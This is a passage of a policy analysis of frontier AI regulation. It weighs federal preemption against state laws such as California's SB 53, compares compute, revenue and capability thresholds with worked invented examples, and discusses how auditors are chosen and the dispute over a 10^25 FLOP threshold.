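Congress never required this comparison for the water plants. The state duty stays in force until an official finds an adequate substitute, and companies avoid filing the same report twice. The July bill's 72-hour rule would probably qualify, since its deadline is shorter than California's 15 days and it covers more incidents. But the provision applies only to incident reports. California has no similar provision for frameworks or transparency reports, so a company could still have to satisfy both governments on those.

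### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling fear that companies will have to follow fifty different laws. In remarks to the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would struggle most with the differences. CCIA's chief economist estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the whole figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

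The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and states passed 131 of these in 2025. The frontier laws are a small and unusually uniform subset. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet all three deadlines. One framework can cover all three states with few changes. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with different requirements. Utah's HB 286, for example, would have added child-protection plans for some chatbots, but it died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

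A better reason for a national law is that the federal government can do things a state can't. It has intelligence about foreign spies and weapons, it already tests unreleased models, and it could stop a dangerous model everywhere in the country. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

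### The case for keeping state duties until federal ones begin

Congress doesn't need to override state laws early to get any of those advantages. Federal officials could test models and issue emergency orders while California's framework rule was still in force. Companies would have to do double paperwork during the overlap, which would be short if the federal duties started on time.

State laws have also given Congress a model to copy. California and New York both considered compulsory outside audits and dropped them, while Illinois adopted them. The FRONTIER Act now contains a yearly audit requirement with much the same terms. If the Senate had kept the ten-year ban in 2025, Illinois might never have tried compulsory audits. Fiefia makes a similar point about the future, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers warned in June that technology companies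 would use the Great American AI Act's ceiling to challenge state measures in court.

Unions and safety groups object to any ceiling. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the head of ARI, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as too weak to be a federal standard, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress stalls. That is an argument for a floor, but somebody would then have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, and a law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. California's revenue test covers the company with $600 million in revenue, which the July bill leaves out of its large tier, but California's incident rule is slower and narrower than the bill's. If courts compared the laws as a whole, a company could spend years arguing about which one applied. Comparing them duty by duty would be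 simpler, but companies would then have to follow parts of each.

The dates in the July bill may also be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a similar plan for a federal framework and found that the plan's main requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and for the bodies that will review them, but sets no deadline for licensing the first of those bodies. The EU postponed its high-risk duties after failing to finish similar preparations on time.

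## Ways to close the gaps and what they cost

Keeping state duties in force until federal ones begin would prevent a period when neither applies, but it wouldn't help with a model that no law covered to begin with. Legislators have other fixes for such models. Each addresses one kind of failure, and most either put some harmless systems under stricter rules or give officials more work than they can do.

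### Designating models below the threshold

Designation deals with the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can put a general-purpose model in the upper tier if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
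- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- results in tests of ability, including how independently the model can act and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

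The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Model C took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If tests showed it was as capable as models trained with twenty times the compute, the Commission could designate it, and its maker would have the same duties as Model A's. The criteria mention biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model would probably still not be covered.

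Officials have to notice a model below the threshold before they can designate it. If there were 1,000 such models and staff could examine 20 a year, examining them all would take 50 years. In practice, officials would depend on tips and public test results, and obscure models would get little attention. The Commission has had full enforcement powers only since August 2026, and there is no well-known case of it designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

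Designation also makes the law less predictable, because a company can calculate its training compute beforehand but can't know whether the Commission will designate its model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem because they include no designation power, so only the legislatures can extend them to cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Reviewing the thresholds

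*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers provide a way to change the number, and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. Laws and proposals differ in who can do this:

| Law or proposal | Who reviews the threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
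| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year | The legislature |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Secretary | Congress, by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | The department, but only upwards |

The entry for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes from Biometric Update. Maldonado prefers the EU's arrangement because the Act expressly requires the Commission to consider gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency.

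In California's first review, due on 1 January 2027, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. The definitions should also be simple to apply, easy for developers to check in advance and easy for outsiders to verify. Training compute does well on all three of these practical criteria, which is a reason to keep it.

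The purpose of the review under SB 53 is to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and developers. As leading developers use more compute, that purpose supports raising the threshold, so a review meant to fix the threshold could exempt more models. The department can also consider technical developments and the scientific literature, which could include evidence about dangerous small models, but no criterion requires it to look for that evidence.

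Legislation is also slow. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen at least threefold, according to the estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collected. The department would therefore have to forecast the following year's models and recommend a threshold for them.

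### Letting test results decide the tier

A law could instead assign models to tiers by ability. Every developer above a low compute threshold would run a standard test, such as one of how well its model finds and exploits software flaws. Models that scored above a set mark would enter the strict tier. That tier would then include capable small models and exclude large, harmless ones.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would consult companies, write a definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a compute threshold for now in its Advanced AI Framework but says a threshold based on abilities may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

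Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50. A model solves 35 with a simple instruction and 62 after testers give it software tools, several attempts and some extra training, a process called elicitation. The second score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, but the developer has an incentive to report the first, which is below the threshold. The law would have to specify how much elicitation testers must do, and that specification would need updating whenever somebody found a better method.

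Test scores also depend partly on chance. If a model solves 47 of the 100 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 37 to 57 percent. Narrowing the range to 3 points either way would take about 1,100 tasks. A cautious legislature could put every model within the margin of error of the threshold into the strict tier, but that would burden more models that are safe.

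Tests also become outdated as models improve. Once ordinary models solve 95 of the 100 tasks, the test puts nearly every model in the strict tier, and officials have to write a harder one. The AI Act avoids this by defining "high-impact" abilities relative to the most advanced models. But a model can then drop out of the upper tier when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Maldonado likes the relative definition because it keeps the category small. But she also wants the category to follow dangerous abilities, and if those become common, the category will have to grow.

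Compute could still trigger the duties that apply during training, since tests on a finished model come too late for those, and test results could determine the rest. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the most advanced models. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. If a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training or use.

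The waiting period would give testers time before the developer relies on the model internally, a stage at which SB 53 requires very little. The delay would also put the developer at a serious disadvantage in a field where competitors are only months apart. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

### Joining the criteria with "or"

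The three states cover a developer only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test. Anthropic proposes instead to cover any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The invented population below has 100 developers with one model each. All their revenue comes from AI.

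| Kind of developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | Research spending | Number | Number with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leaders | 10²⁷ | $5 billion | $8 billion | 5 | 4 |
| New laboratories with rich investors | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $2 billion | 3 | 2 |
| Small laboratories at the frontier | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $300 million | 2 | 1 |
| Large software companies | 4 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | $2 billion | 10 | 2 |
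| Start-ups with mid-sized models | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $100 million | 20 | 2 |
| Makers of small models | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | $50 million | 60 | 3 |

Four possible rules give these results:

| Rule for the strict tier | Developers covered | Dangerous models missed | Developers of safe models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁶, and over $500 million in revenue (the states) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
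| Over 10²⁶, and over either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Over 10²⁵, and over either of those amounts (Anthropic) | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Over 10²⁵, with no size test | 40 | 3 | 29 |

Adding the research test to the states' rule catches two more dangerous models and burdens one more safe developer. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ catches another two but burdens eight. Abolishing the size test catches three more and burdens 19. Different figures would change these ratios, but the first step will often burden the fewest safe developers for each dangerous model it catches, because the developers it adds have already trained a frontier model and have a lot of money.

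The dollar thresholds also affect which laboratories are covered. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending as examples. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would have been covered under those figures, but isn't under the later ones.

Each additional "or" also lets in the mistakes of another criterion. Suppose a law used three tests of danger, each of which misses 40 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and the errors are independent. If failing any one test put a model in the strict tier, the law would miss

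0.4³ = 6.4 percent

of the dangerous models but burden

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

of the safe ones. If a model had to fail all three, the law would burden almost no safe models and miss 78 percent of the dangerous ones.

### Comparing laws before excluding a system

None of these changes helps when the law excludes a system because another law covers it. Legislators can instead require officials to compare the two laws duty by duty, as GAO did with the chemical programmes, and lift only the duties that have a full equivalent in the other law.

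For the invented power-grid controller, the comparison might look like this:

| Duty in the AI law | What the energy law requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | A binding assessment, but only of storms and broken equipment | Keep the AI duty |
| Report accidents | Binding reports of every blackout within 24 hours | Lift the AI duty |
| Test resistance to tampering | Voluntary guidance | Keep the AI duty |
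| Keep logs | Binding, but only for companies with over a million customers | Lift it for those companies only |

The company would file one accident report instead of two, and the controller would still need a test for tampering. If officials had counted only matching subjects, as GAO did, the energy law would have scored four out of four.

The comparison takes officials time, and its value depends on what happens afterwards. DHS and the EPA took 21 months to confirm the gaps at water plants after GAO asked them to look. According to GAO, they then decided against the legislative proposal it had recommended and instead offered voluntary help to the plants they considered most at risk and a new voluntary scheme for sharing information. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although the exclusion was still in the statute when CFATS expired.

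The delay did not hurt the water plants, because they were exempt in the meantime. If the strict duties apply until officials identify equivalent requirements, as under California's rule on federal incident reports, companies have a reason to help finish that work.

Someone independent also has to make the comparison. Under the equivalence test in Anthropic's framework, Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. In October 2026, the company circulated a draft federal bill that would override some of those laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, replied that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't override anything. The blogger thezvi includes his comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft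 AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### Shared registers

A register of who falls under which law would help with both duplication and gaps. In 2021, GAO made seven recommendations, four of which were for agencies to identify the chemical sites they had in common. DHS, the EPA, the Department of Transportation and the explosives regulator set up a joint procedure in January 2022, and within two months they had found that most CFATS sites also fell under other programmes.

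A fifth recommendation dealt with the paperwork. In October 2022, DHS published a list of measures taken under other programmes that sites could reuse for CFATS, but sites had only nine months to benefit from it before the programme ended. The remaining two recommendations concerned water plants. GAO has closed all seven as implemented, so agencies can make this kind of fix within about two years if they want to.

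The joint procedure started from the sites that CFATS already regulated, so it could detect overlaps between programmes but not sites that no programme covered. Finding uncovered sites takes data from outside the regulated group, such as sales records. For AI, the equivalent would be cloud companies' and data centres' records of who has rented enough chips for a large training run.

New York and Illinois will list large developers, and the EU has a database of high-risk systems, but none of these lists links a product to the model inside it. Giving each model one identification number across these lists would let a regulator who finds a flaw in a hiring program look up the hospital and bank software built on the same model. Similar numbers for chemical sites would have spared GAO from matching them by name. However, a complete list of powerful unreleased models would be useful to spies, so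 at least part of it would have to stay confidential.

### Auditors and who chooses them

Audits address companies that are in the right tier but conceal something or break their promises. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the state House unanimously passed the bill requiring them despite opposition from technology trade groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their endorsement suggests that neither company expects the audits to be much of a burden.

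An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because a strict auditor may not be hired again. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them on the same condition as in Illinois. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but objected that it didn't require auditors to have a government licence. Without that requirement, he expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

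Anthropic's own framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests remedies, including government ratings of evaluators, random assignment and payment from a common industry fund. If two out of ten auditors are lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one every year. With random assignment, the chance of getting a lenient one three years in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping, according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

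Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and Anthropic admits that a mature group of them doesn't exist yet. A strict licensing system would worsen the shortage at first. Ziosi also says California still needs stronger evaluation and assessment.

An audit also achieves little if the company can ignore it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found that the June draft of the Great American AI Act had independent verifiers recommend improvements but didn't require companies to make them. An aide to Representative Trahan said the introduced version would require companies to make the improvements.

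Even an excellent audit system reaches only the companies in the tier, so in Illinois it would leave out Models A and B.

### The dispute over a 10²⁵ threshold

Most of these fixes widen the strict tier, and the usual objection is that they burden companies whose models pose little risk. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, raised this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

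On 30 November he added that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Simple arithmetic supports the second point. At Heim and Koessler's price, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10²⁷ FLOP run about $700 million. If compliance costs $2 million a year (an invented figure), it adds 29 percent to the cost of the smaller run and 0.3 percent to that of the larger.

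The first point is weaker than it sounds because, on Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, a hundredfold gap closes in one to four years. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP around 2030 might therefore match the leading models of 2026. Sacks could reply that society will have adapted by then, and that the law should follow whatever is most advanced at the time.

Cimino's statement answered critics on preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but the parts that thezvi reproduced don't defend the 10²⁵ figure. Anthropic's best answer is the size test in its framework, which would exempt a start-up that trains a $7 million model because it is far below both $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but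 Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size test to the framework without saying whether the draft bill includes it. Sacks is right about start-ups if the draft leaves the test out. Even if the test is included, his objection still applies to large software companies with mid-sized models, like the ten in the invented population, eight of which had safe models.

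Both sides have interests at stake. Venture capitalists invest in start-ups, and Anthropic could afford the duties better than most of its competitors. Anthropic's draft would also bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and would let Commerce do so only through a judge. In June 2026 the government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports.

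Sacks had argued more broadly in August that compulsory testing would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there has to comply with more rules than OpenAI does at the federal level. The comparison shows that regulation can coexist with competition, but it doesn't address queues, because restaurants don't need an inspector's approval for every new dish. Queues are a real risk under Amodei's November proposals if there are too few testers, whereas the October draft would let a company release a model unless a judge stopped it. To address competition with China, Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips so that American companies can be more careful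 without falling behind.

Maldonado calls the burden of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and says a wide tier makes rules meant to be exceptional less targeted. She also accepts that a narrow tier leaves out risky models. She proposes defining the tier by what models can do, which would reduce both errors if the tests were good. But the agency would need access to models below the current thresholds to test their abilities.

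Legislators can also keep the wide threshold and make the first duty cheap. In the invented population, 40 developers have models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 11 of them have a dangerous model. Giving all 40 the full set of duties at $2 million each would cost $80 million a year. Suppose instead that each pays $100,000 a year for a screening test, and only flagged developers take on the full duties. The test correctly flags nine of the 11 dangerous models and wrongly flags three safe ones. The tests would cost $4 million and the full duties for the 12 flagged developers would cost $24 million. Companies would save $52 million a year, but two dangerous models would not be subject to the full duties.
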